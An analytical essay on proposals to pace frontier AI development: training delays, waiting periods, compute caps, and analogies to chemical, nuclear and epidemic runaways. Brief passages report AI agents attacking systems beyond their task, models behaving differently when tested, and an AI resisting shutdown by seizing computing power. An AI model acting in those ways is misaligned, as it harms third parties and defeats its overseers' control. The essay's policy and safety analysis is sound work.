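Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company wants time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It also wants to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety projects from teams that make Anthropic's models more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, adds that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the safety work falls short in January. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime.

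The second measure is a waiting period. Anthropic will keep any new model stronger than its existing ones out of capability research for the first 14 days, according to a commitment by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Safety and security staff can use the model immediately, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), which notes that Anthropic calls these steps experiments and not permanent commitments.

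Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wants a legal speed limit. He suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He aims to stop companies from reaching what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He also proposes letting regulators block the training or use of a model whose capabilities have outgrown its safeguards.

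OpenAI proposes a limit on capability rather than a delay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the leading companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Unlike a waiting period, such a limit would hold until the safeguards were adequate. But it needs a reliable measure of capability, and perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggests, can miss gains from reinforcement learning.

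The AI Futures Project proposes the most far-reaching plan, an international slowdown called Plan A. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes some of the plan's main features. The United States and China would have to agree to it, and ideally other countries would join. All AI research would become public, so companies would gain less by racing ahead and find it harder to hide secret work. Outside assessors would judge whether further development was safe enough. Engineers would refit data centres to run finished models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years, possibly decades, compared with about a year if the United States slowed down alone.

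### Why six weeks may gain only a few days

Delaying one training run by six weeks has a much smaller effect than stopping all research for six weeks, at least in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that delaying the run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

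The main assumption behind this estimate is that the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues. Two and a half days is 6% of six weeks, so in the model Anthropic still makes about 94% of the progress it would have made in that time. Researchers can keep looking for better methods and testing them in smaller experiments, and the run that starts in January can use what they have found since November. If half of the progress in those weeks had depended on starting the large run on time, the delay would have been three weeks.

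The estimate covers only the training delay. Moving more than 100 people out of capability research could slow progress further, and better security could be worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date.

### A fixed wait in a faster loop

A waiting period affects every new model, so its effect depends on the loop's generation time. Suppose for now that the loop stands still during the wait:

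| Generation time | Added by a 14-day wait | Added by a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 12% | 50% |
| 30 days | 47% | 200% |
| 7 days | 200% | 857% |

A waiting period for each new model slows a fast loop of AI improvement much more than a slow one, because a company that trains new models more often has to wait more often. A chemical inhibitor has the opposite effect, because a faster reaction uses it up sooner.

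A fixed waiting period also rules out a vertical asymptote, as long as it applies to every way AI improves itself. Ord showed that an asymptote requires infinitely many cycles of self-improvement in a finite time. If every cycle takes at least 14 days, at most 26 fit into a year.

A 14-day wait still allows very fast growth. If each trip multiplied A by 1.5, the 26 trips possible in a year would multiply it nearly 38,000-fold. A 60-day wait would allow six trips and growth of about elevenfold. A 14-day wait might therefore fail to prevent what most people would call a runaway, even though it rules out a vertical asymptote.

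Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The comparison is inexact. Control rods can shrink each generation of neutrons until the reaction dies away, but a waiting period makes each cycle of the loop take longer without reducing the gain from that cycle, so it cannot by itself bring a self-sustaining loop below its threshold.

### Work that continues during the wait

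The percentages in the table are too high, because a company can keep doing research with its previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research twice as fast, the old one does seven days' worth of the new one's work in a 14-day wait, so the company loses only seven days. The wait then adds 6% to a 120-day generation, 23% to a 30-day one and 100% to a 7-day one, which is half of what the table shows. If the new model would make research only 10% faster, the company loses little more than one day per generation.

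Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find the same effect in the AI Futures Project's model. They explain that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the one that has to wait. In their simulation, a 14-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. Häggström, a mathematician who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, had earlier made a rougher estimate of 84 days, assuming six more generations of Claude with a 14-day wait for each and no progress during the waits. He considered those assumptions generous, and the simulated delay is less than half as long.

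A cap on the computing power used for capability research would gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move most of their chips from capability research to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. They estimate the effect of limiting capability research to 15% of computing power, starting in January 2027.

| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Source |
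|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
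| 15% cap on research chips | Intelligence explosion | about 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock used the same forecasting group's model as Lifland, so their results do not independently confirm his. Lifland calls his figures for the longer wait highly uncertain. In estimating them, he assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous.

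In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. Gould and Bostock point out that the waiting period he now proposes would gain less time than that. Among the measures in the table, only the cap comes close to gaining a year or two.

A cap and a waiting period slow AI at different stages. According to the AI Futures Project, limiting AI research to a fixed share of chips causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. A waiting period, during which researchers may use only older models, has more effect later, when each new model would make a larger difference. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean slightly favour the cap but would ideally combine the two, because the cap works immediately and the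 waiting period has longer-term benefits.

### When the waiting period starts

The wording of a waiting period can weaken it too. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a company should send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The company could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, but training could continue in the meantime.

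Under this version, a checkpoint saved ten days before the end of training would complete a 14-day wait four days after training ended. If that checkpoint was nearly as good as the finished model, the company would lose only those four days. But stopping all training during the wait would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and they could save up better methods to use as soon as training resumed.

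Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so it might not apply to a series of small improvements. It may also not cover improvements to the software around an older model. For example, Weco's AI agent improved another agent by rewriting that agent's code, which did not require a new model.

### A lead that can run out

The loop does not use up a waiting period, but it may make a company less willing to keep one. If the loop stopped during the wait, a company with a 120-day generation time would lose about 10% of its speed, while one with a 7-day generation time would lose two thirds. A rival without the rule would pull ahead much faster in the second case, so the rule would be hardest to keep when it was having the most effect. Similarly, heat causes a chemical inhibitor to be used up faster.

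Slowing down can use up a company's lead over its rivals. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use half of that lead. A company also can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it may not know how much of its lead remains. Similarly, the crew of a ship carrying styrene can't tell how much inhibitor remains if they have no way to test for it.

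The parallel is weaker for the American lead over China, because Chinese companies depend partly on American research. They can train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and can adopt or steal American methods. The AI Futures Project puts the lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. That implies China would progress at one third to two thirds of the earlier American pace during the stop. A lead can also grow again once the leader speeds up, whereas used-up TBC has to be replaced.

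Political support can run out as well. According to Parekh, the heads of several other AI companies endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours, but Washington then called it a hoax. By the end of November, a White House accord had recommended steps similar to his proposal to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Nobody can predict from such reversals how long support for a slowdown would last. An accident could also increase support. One of Amodei's two stated reasons for wanting to slow down is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

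The AI Futures Project warns that a plan to wait for clearer danger might fail because the government might change its mind, or because AI might pass more dangerous milestones before people agreed that it had reached the first. The second problem resembles styrene thickening before anyone adds the short stop. Unlike a tank of styrene, however, institutions can improve with practice, and the AI Futures Project recommends testing mild versions of its rules immediately so that strict ones work when people need them.

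### Chips and companies outside the agreement

A rule that covers only some of the world's AI research is like an inhibitor that has not mixed into the whole tank. Anthropic's waiting period does not apply to OpenAI, and an American law would not apply to research in China. An international agreement could miss chips that inspectors do not know about, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute".

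A company's reports on its chips may also differ from the work those chips actually do. The full version of Dean and Larsen's proposal would have each company record every job that runs on its chips and classify it as capability research or something else. An independent auditor would check the totals, which the company might publish every two weeks. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. With further safeguards, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all a company's chips, a company with an allowance of 15% could secretly use about 21%, or two fifths more than it was allowed.

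Auditors would find some work hard to classify, since a method for making models more reliable may also make them more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests setting aside chips for safety research and requiring companies to publish the results. A company could still use those chips to make its models more capable, but it would pay for all of the research while its competitors also benefited.

Poor mixing is only a partial parallel. In a badly mixed tank, the hot styrene keeps reacting without any input from the treated styrene around it. AI companies outside an agreement may depend on companies inside it for models to distil and methods to copy, so slowing the leaders could slow them too. They may also depend on the same suppliers. Carlsmith argues that the need for large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain gives governments significant leverage. Controls on that supply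 chain could reach companies that never signed the agreement. But a company outside the agreement might build a dangerous system without first affecting anyone else's research, so covering most of the world's laboratories might not be enough.

Slowing down may also require good security, much as TBC requires oxygen. If a rival steals a new model on the third day of a 14-day wait, the other eleven days restrain only the company that trained it. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out foreign intelligence services. It suggests that slowing down while improving security could even increase the American lead, by preventing China from obtaining the most capable systems soon after American companies build them. Theft would make the wait less useful and more harmful to the company that kept it, but it would not disable the rule as a lack of oxygen disables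 TBC, because the company would still be waiting.

### Unused computing power

Chips can accumulate during a slowdown, much as unreacted monomer does in a cold reactor. The AI Futures Project calls these chips "dry tinder" and warns that they could cause very fast progress if an international agreement collapsed.

Suppose that a company uses 64% of its chips for capability research, as in an example that Larsen and Dean give, and then a 15% cap takes effect. Suppose also that its total supply of chips doubles every six months:

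| | All chips | Chips used for capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the cap | 100 | 64 |
| After a year under the cap | 400 | 60 |
| Just after the cap ends | 400 | 256 |

After a year under the cap, capability research has slightly fewer chips than when the cap began. When the cap ends, the number of chips more than quadruples overnight. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, research becomes roughly twice as fast. That may not wipe out the year's delay, but it gives people less time to react after the cap ends.

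AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions that must both hold for progress to be rapid after a restriction. The policy must end suddenly or someone must evade it, and developers must be able to catch up with where they would otherwise have been. Governments can avoid a sudden end by lifting a cap gradually. If they raised the allowance by five percentage points a month, the return from 15% to 64% would take about ten months. Whether developers can catch up depends partly on how much research has to happen in sequence, since more chips do not let an experiment start before the one it depends on has finished.

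*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a related argument against an early, absolute pause. If the pause ends before AI reaches the critical stage, people may have no more time at that stage than they would have had without the pause, and possibly less. The essay argues instead for caps that rise over time or taxes whose rates can change, because governments could tighten them as they learned more about when the danger would arrive.

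The collapse of an agreement would be a particular problem for Plan A, because a very large stock of chips might build up before then. The AI Futures Project therefore included "mutually assured compute destruction" in the plan. The countries would be able to destroy one another's chips, so none could expect to keep its own after breaking the agreement.

Styrene is used up when it reacts, but a chip that does research this year can do research again next year. In the example, the company would have had 256 chips for research by the end of the year even without the cap. The cap changes how capable the software is when those chips become available. Unlike monomer waiting in a reactor, chips held back from capability research can do other useful work, such as serving paying customers or running safety research that makes the eventual return to capability research less dangerous.

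### The dispute over a full pause

Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons:

- Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
- AI has great benefits.
- Developers can build it safely, and Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He wants to slow down now. In his September essay, he argued that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can teach them a great deal, so he thinks developers can make good use of extra time.

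The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two governments could then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume their work, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

Lifland thinks the two sides disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international coordination. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If they need many years, the American lead is far too short, and any solution has to include China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains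 that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that careful work can make AI safe enough.

Others want a pause for similar reasons. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Häggström goes further and says that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei will not adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless a law also binds his competitors.

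Competition with China counts against a pause if the American lead is as short as most estimates suggest. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that computing power is the more important advantage, and that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. As AI takes over more research, chips increasingly substitute for researchers, so the country with more chips could regain speed after a slowdown. Parrack notes that this argument could fail if, for example, China combined its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls stopped working. The advantage also matters less if China needs only to reach some dangerous capability, not to overtake the United States.

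A pause would also postpone the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If cures depend on more capable models, a year's pause could delay them too long to save some patients. But some benefits can continue during a slowdown, because companies can still offer their existing models. Under the AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers.

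It may be possible to reduce the risk without delaying new capabilities. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a laboratory divides its chips among safety research, capability research and serving customers. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when new capabilities arrive. For the same loss of service to customers, the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. This supports Amodei's view that developers can reduce the risk without a pause, but a 51% chance of catastrophe is far above the very small risk he has in mind. The result also depends on assumptions about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

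The AI Futures Project's support for an immediate pause depends partly on its forecasts. When it wrote *How to pace the US frontier*, its staff all thought aggressive slowing would be right once AI could roughly automate all of software engineering. They disagreed about whether to start immediately, partly because their estimates for reaching that stage ranged from 2027 to 2030. In November, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic led them to revise their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of that happening before 2029.

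## Where the chemical comparison breaks down

Some differences between a runaway styrene reaction and AI research give people more time to intervene, some give them less, and some only make the time harder to estimate. Nuclear chain reactions and epidemics also sustain themselves, and they differ in how easy it is to act early.

### Measuring the process in advance

A chemist can heat a few grams of styrene in a calorimeter, repeat the test as often as necessary and calculate what a full tank will do. Semenov could use measured reaction rates to calculate a delay of minutes or hours before an explosion.

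The AI loop is running for the first time, and nobody knows how well a small experiment predicts the behaviour of the whole. Its constants may also change as it runs, whereas styrene's activation energy stays the same whatever the tank's owner does. Researchers measured the returns to research while people were doing most of the work, and those returns may be different when AI does more of it. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains it with the Phillips curve, a trade-off between inflation and unemployment that economists observed while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the curve shifted.

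This weakens any estimate of the threshold or the slow stage (premises 1 and 2), so it makes the intervention window less certain without making it shorter on average. The uncertainty still matters. Suppose the time left is equally likely to be 6 or 18 months, and noticing, deciding and acting take 8 months. The average window is 4 months, but half the time people act 2 months too late.

Measured constants don't rule out surprises either. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test. The explosion was three times as powerful as expected because the designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert.

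### How the process ends

A runaway in styrene ends when the styrene has reacted. AI improvement probably has limits too, but nobody knows where they are. Ord lists several candidates in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information missing from training data. AI could reach one of these limits long before the others. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, of whom 11 mentioned computing power as a possible constraint and five mentioned data. A new kind of chip or model could raise a limit, whereas a tonne of styrene can release only a fixed amount of heat.

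Uncertainty about the limits on recursive AI improvement affects premise 1. A low limit could stop the acceleration before AI became dangerous, so nobody would need an intervention window. If the limits are high, the process may not end by itself before AI becomes dangerous. The window and the harm from missing it are therefore less certain than for a chemical tank, where a chemist can at least estimate the harm.

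### Improvement in steps

The feedback in a tank is almost immediate, while AI improves in steps, each time a new model or tool comes into use. Ord compares this stepwise growth to the howl from a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are often too short to hear individually. The steps in AI research can last months.

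When AI improves in steps, the slow stage is harder to recognise (premise 4), and the window is narrower for people who depend on tests of each new model. A chemical plant's crew can read a thermometer every hour, but these observers get a reading only when a new model appears. If a company finishes a model every four months and ten months are left, they will get two more readings. One step could also take the loop from just below the threshold to well above it.

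People who can veto the next step have more time to intervene. A large training run has to be scheduled, funded and supplied with thousands of chips, so a company or regulator has an obvious moment to refuse permission. There is no such moment when developers make frequent small changes to the software around a model.

### Switching it off

People can halt AI research by stopping work or withdrawing the computers, but nobody can switch off a hot tank of styrene, because the material and heat that drive the reaction are already inside. This difference widens the window, since people could act within hours once someone with authority had decided. AI research also has no equivalent of the temperature of no return as long as people control the computers. But the same difference weakens premise 3, because if people can be sure of stopping the loop late, they have less reason to accept the drawbacks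 of stopping it early.

The switch might not stay reliable. A company that stops research still has its models and methods, so it can resume, much as a cooled tank of dinitrophenol still contains its catalyst. AI systems might also find ways to keep running. Yudkowsky points out that uranium bricks "will not try to shove the rod back out" when someone inserts a control rod, whereas an AI pursuing a goal may look for a way around an obstacle, for instance by stealing poorly defended computing power. Damping that depends on a switch satisfies premise 5 only while the switch controls every computer that matters.

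### Responses to measurement and restraint

Unlike the molecules in a reaction, companies and states change their plans when they expect a restriction. Suppose a government announces a cap on research chips six months before it takes effect. A company that uses 40% of its chips for capability research might raise this to 80% in the meantime. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, the company would do about eight and a half months of research, at its earlier pace, in those six months.

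Companies may also hide their progress. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. The most common reason they gave was that releasing the models would help competitors. Two interviewees treated such a decision as a milestone, so outsiders might infer something about a company's progress from its silence. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so a reassuring test result is weaker evidence than a thermometer reading.

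These responses affect premises 4 and 5. They mostly narrow the window, but they can also widen it, because companies that see a warning can agree to slow down.

### Benefits of the process

A runaway reaction in a storage tank helps nobody, but faster AI research could produce new medicines and other benefits. A polystyrene factory is a closer match in this respect, because its operators want the reaction to happen.

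The benefits mean that damping early gives up more (premise 3), and they can narrow the window for action by prolonging the argument about whether to act. One researcher told Field and colleagues that red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a strong response, could hold back useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. Faster progress also brings problems forward. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that well-aligned superintelligence could solve some of them, but that others will arrive before it does.

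### Delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor

Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison starts from what happens when a uranium atom splits. It releases neutrons, which can split other atoms and release more. Yudkowsky describes the multiplication factor k, the ratio of one generation of neutrons to the last, as a kind of return on investment and uses it to sort views about AI into three groups:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Each improvement leads to less than one further improvement, and progress peters out.
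- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI speeds up economic growth gradually, with the rest of the world still contributing most of the progress.
- In an "explosion", k is well above 1 even when counting only the fastest kinds of feedback.

Fermi's first reactor, with its k of 1.0006, had a doubling time of two minutes. That is surprisingly long, because Yudkowsky's figures imply that a generation of neutrons normally takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The doubling was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons, called delayed neutrons, come out late, when fragments of the split atoms break down further. The rest are called prompt neutrons.

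In Fermi's reactor, every 1,000 neutrons led to 1,000.6 in the next generation, of which 994.6 were prompt and 6 were delayed. With prompt neutrons alone, each generation would have been about 0.5% smaller than the last, and the reaction would have died away. It could therefore grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived, many seconds later. Over 28 minutes the neutron level doubled 14 times, a rise of about 16,000-fold. If every 1,000 neutrons had led to 1,000.6 prompt neutrons, the same rise would have taken 1.4 seconds.

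A reactor therefore has two thresholds. At k = 1 it begins to sustain itself, and at about 1.006 it becomes prompt critical, which means that it no longer needs the delayed neutrons. The doubling times below come from a simplified calculation with one average delay, fitted to Yudkowsky's figures:

| k | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 2 minutes |
| 1.003 | 13 seconds |
| 1.005 | 3 seconds |
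| 1.010 | 0.015 seconds |

An operator has time to move a control rod in the first case but not in the last, although k differs by less than 1% between them. Fermi knew about both thresholds before he started and stopped well short of the second. The reactor had few conventional safety measures, so *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* credits the safe outcome to this understanding. It argues that nobody understands AI nearly as well.

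The reactor differs from styrene on premise 2, because its useful slow stage comes after the first threshold. It also differs on premise 3, because lowering k by 0.0006 would have stopped the growth as well after 28 minutes as after two. By 28 minutes the reactor was producing thousands of times as much radiation, but the control rod would not have had to move any further than at two minutes.

### The slow part of the AI loop

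An AI system would be "prompt critical", in Yudkowsky's use of the term, if it could quickly turn each gain into further gains without waiting for new chip factories. The counterpart of delayed neutrons would be a slow step that the improvement loop still needs. Chips and people's time are both candidates. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates feedback through software from the slower feedback through chip technology and chip production. A researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that human time would "drop out" as a constraint once models could judge their own answers well enough.

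A made-up example shows how a slow step could keep the loop under control. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.1 further improvements on average. AI working alone makes 0.9 of them a week later. The other 0.2 need people and arrive after half a year. The number of new improvements per week then doubles about every eight months. If the people stopped work, that number would eventually fall by 10% a week.

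Suppose AI gets better at working alone, so that the 0.9 rises to 1.1 while people contribute as much as before. The doubling time drops to about six and a half weeks. If people then stop work, it rises only to about seven weeks. They have lost control over the loop even though their contribution had not fallen.

The second threshold may be less abrupt for AI than for a reactor. In the example, AI growth became about five times as fast, whereas the reactor's doubling time fell from minutes to hundredths of a second. The AI threshold is also easier to cross by accident. Physics fixes the share of delayed neutrons, but companies choose how much of their research depends on people, and they have strong commercial reasons to reduce that dependence. The window is wide while the slow step is essential and narrows as companies automate it.

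Keeping people involved would not by itself preserve the delay. A manager who approves every AI proposal within a minute adds almost nothing to the generation time. The useful measurement is how fast AI would keep improving without human contributions, which is harder to determine than the number of people still working in the laboratory.

### Epidemics

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose each person infects two others five days after being infected. One case then leads to 1,024 new cases on day fifty. Health workers have to prevent just over half of all infections to make the epidemic shrink, whether they start on the first day or the fiftieth. But tracing the contacts of one person takes far less work than tracing the contacts of a thousand. Premise 3 therefore holds for the total effort but not for the share of infections they have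 to prevent.

Epidemics resemble AI research in two ways that styrene doesn't. People change their behaviour as the danger becomes obvious, and an infection can return from a country that didn't control it, much as methods can spread from a company outside an agreement. Chance also matters while cases are few. If each infected person infects two others on average, with random variation, about one in five outbreaks that start from a single case will die out on their own. Similarly, one failed attempt at a self-improving AI would be weak evidence that the loop was below its threshold.

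### Conclusions that do not depend on styrene

Styrene, reactors and epidemics share a threshold, but they differ in what it takes to stop the growth once it has begun:

| | Styrene tank | Reactor | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for growth | The reaction makes heat faster than the tank loses it | Each neutron leads to more than one other | Each case leads to more than one other |
| Percentage growth rate | Rises as the tank warms | Constant while k is constant | Roughly constant at first |
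| Damping that stops the growth | Increases as the tank warms | The same cut in k at any neutron level | The same share of infections at any number of cases |
| Advantage of acting early | Less heat to remove | Less radiation and heat | Fewer people to trace and treat |

Semenov noted that physicists studying nuclear chain reactions in the late 1930s found the same kind of sharp threshold that chemists had found in branching reactions. He thought such a threshold was characteristic of any branched chain, despite the difference in principle between atoms and molecules.

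Three conclusions hold for all of these processes. Growth depends on whether gains exceed losses, so a restraint that leaves the process above its threshold only slows it. A shorter generation time leaves less time to react, even if each generation brings the same gain. A process is also smaller at the beginning, so acting early takes less effort wherever the effort required depends on size.

Other conclusions depend on the chemistry. The damping needed doubles each time the time left halves, because the Arrhenius law makes styrene react faster as it warms. Neither Fermi's reactor nor an early epidemic follows that rule, and the AI equation follows it only if p is above 1. The temperature of no return also depends on how the Arrhenius law interacts with cooling. A restraint running out unseen is less specific to chemistry, since immunity to a disease can also fade unnoticed.

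### The case against analogies

People can get almost any answer they like by choosing the right comparison. Yudkowsky calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis". The economist Robin Hanson compared advanced AI to the arrival of farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week to every month. The futurist Ray Kurzweil treated advanced AI as a continuation of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Another writer grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. All three appealed to history, but we can't tell from history alone which comparison is correct.

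Styrene is especially open to this objection because a tank that warms slowly and needs little cooling at first has two of the five premises built in. Anyone who starts from styrene has therefore assumed much of what they want to show. Someone who started from an atomic bomb would conclude that there is no time to act, and someone who started from a savings account would see no threshold. The equations are similar because people chose them to describe growth that feeds on itself, so the similarity proves little. People are also tempted to trust the rest of a comparison once a few parts fit. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he does not mean his nuclear example as an argument by analogy.

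A defender of analogies can reply that they supply useful questions and equations, even though they aren't evidence. The styrene comparison suggests asking which restraints on AI research are running out, and the nuclear one suggests asking which slow steps the loop still needs. Researchers can answer both questions by studying AI companies, without assuming that companies behave like chemicals. The equations show what an assumption implies, so researchers can test it. For example, if AI efficiency took longer to double each time while chips and staff stayed constant, the assumption that p is constant and above 1 would be wrong.

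Yudkowsky recommends looking beyond the curves and modelling their causes, such as how progress depends on the speed and number of researchers. Hanson distrusts this approach because new abstractions are easy to invent, and he wants people to test them on familiar cases first. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. Chemists have successfully tested chemical kinetics many times on familiar reactions, but researchers have had few chances to test models of AI research in this way.

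One weakness of the reply is that a comparison also influences which questions people forget to ask. The styrene comparison leads people to think about thermometers and inhibitors, but gives them no reason to ask whether the tank's owner profits from the reaction or whether the contents might work against the cooling. Using several comparisons reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because styrene, uranium and viruses don't make plans. Some arguments about AI risk also don't depend on a runaway. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the same website as the account of Fermi's reactor, says that feedback loops often cause thresholds, but that the book's case against building superintelligence would stand even if AI improved slowly.
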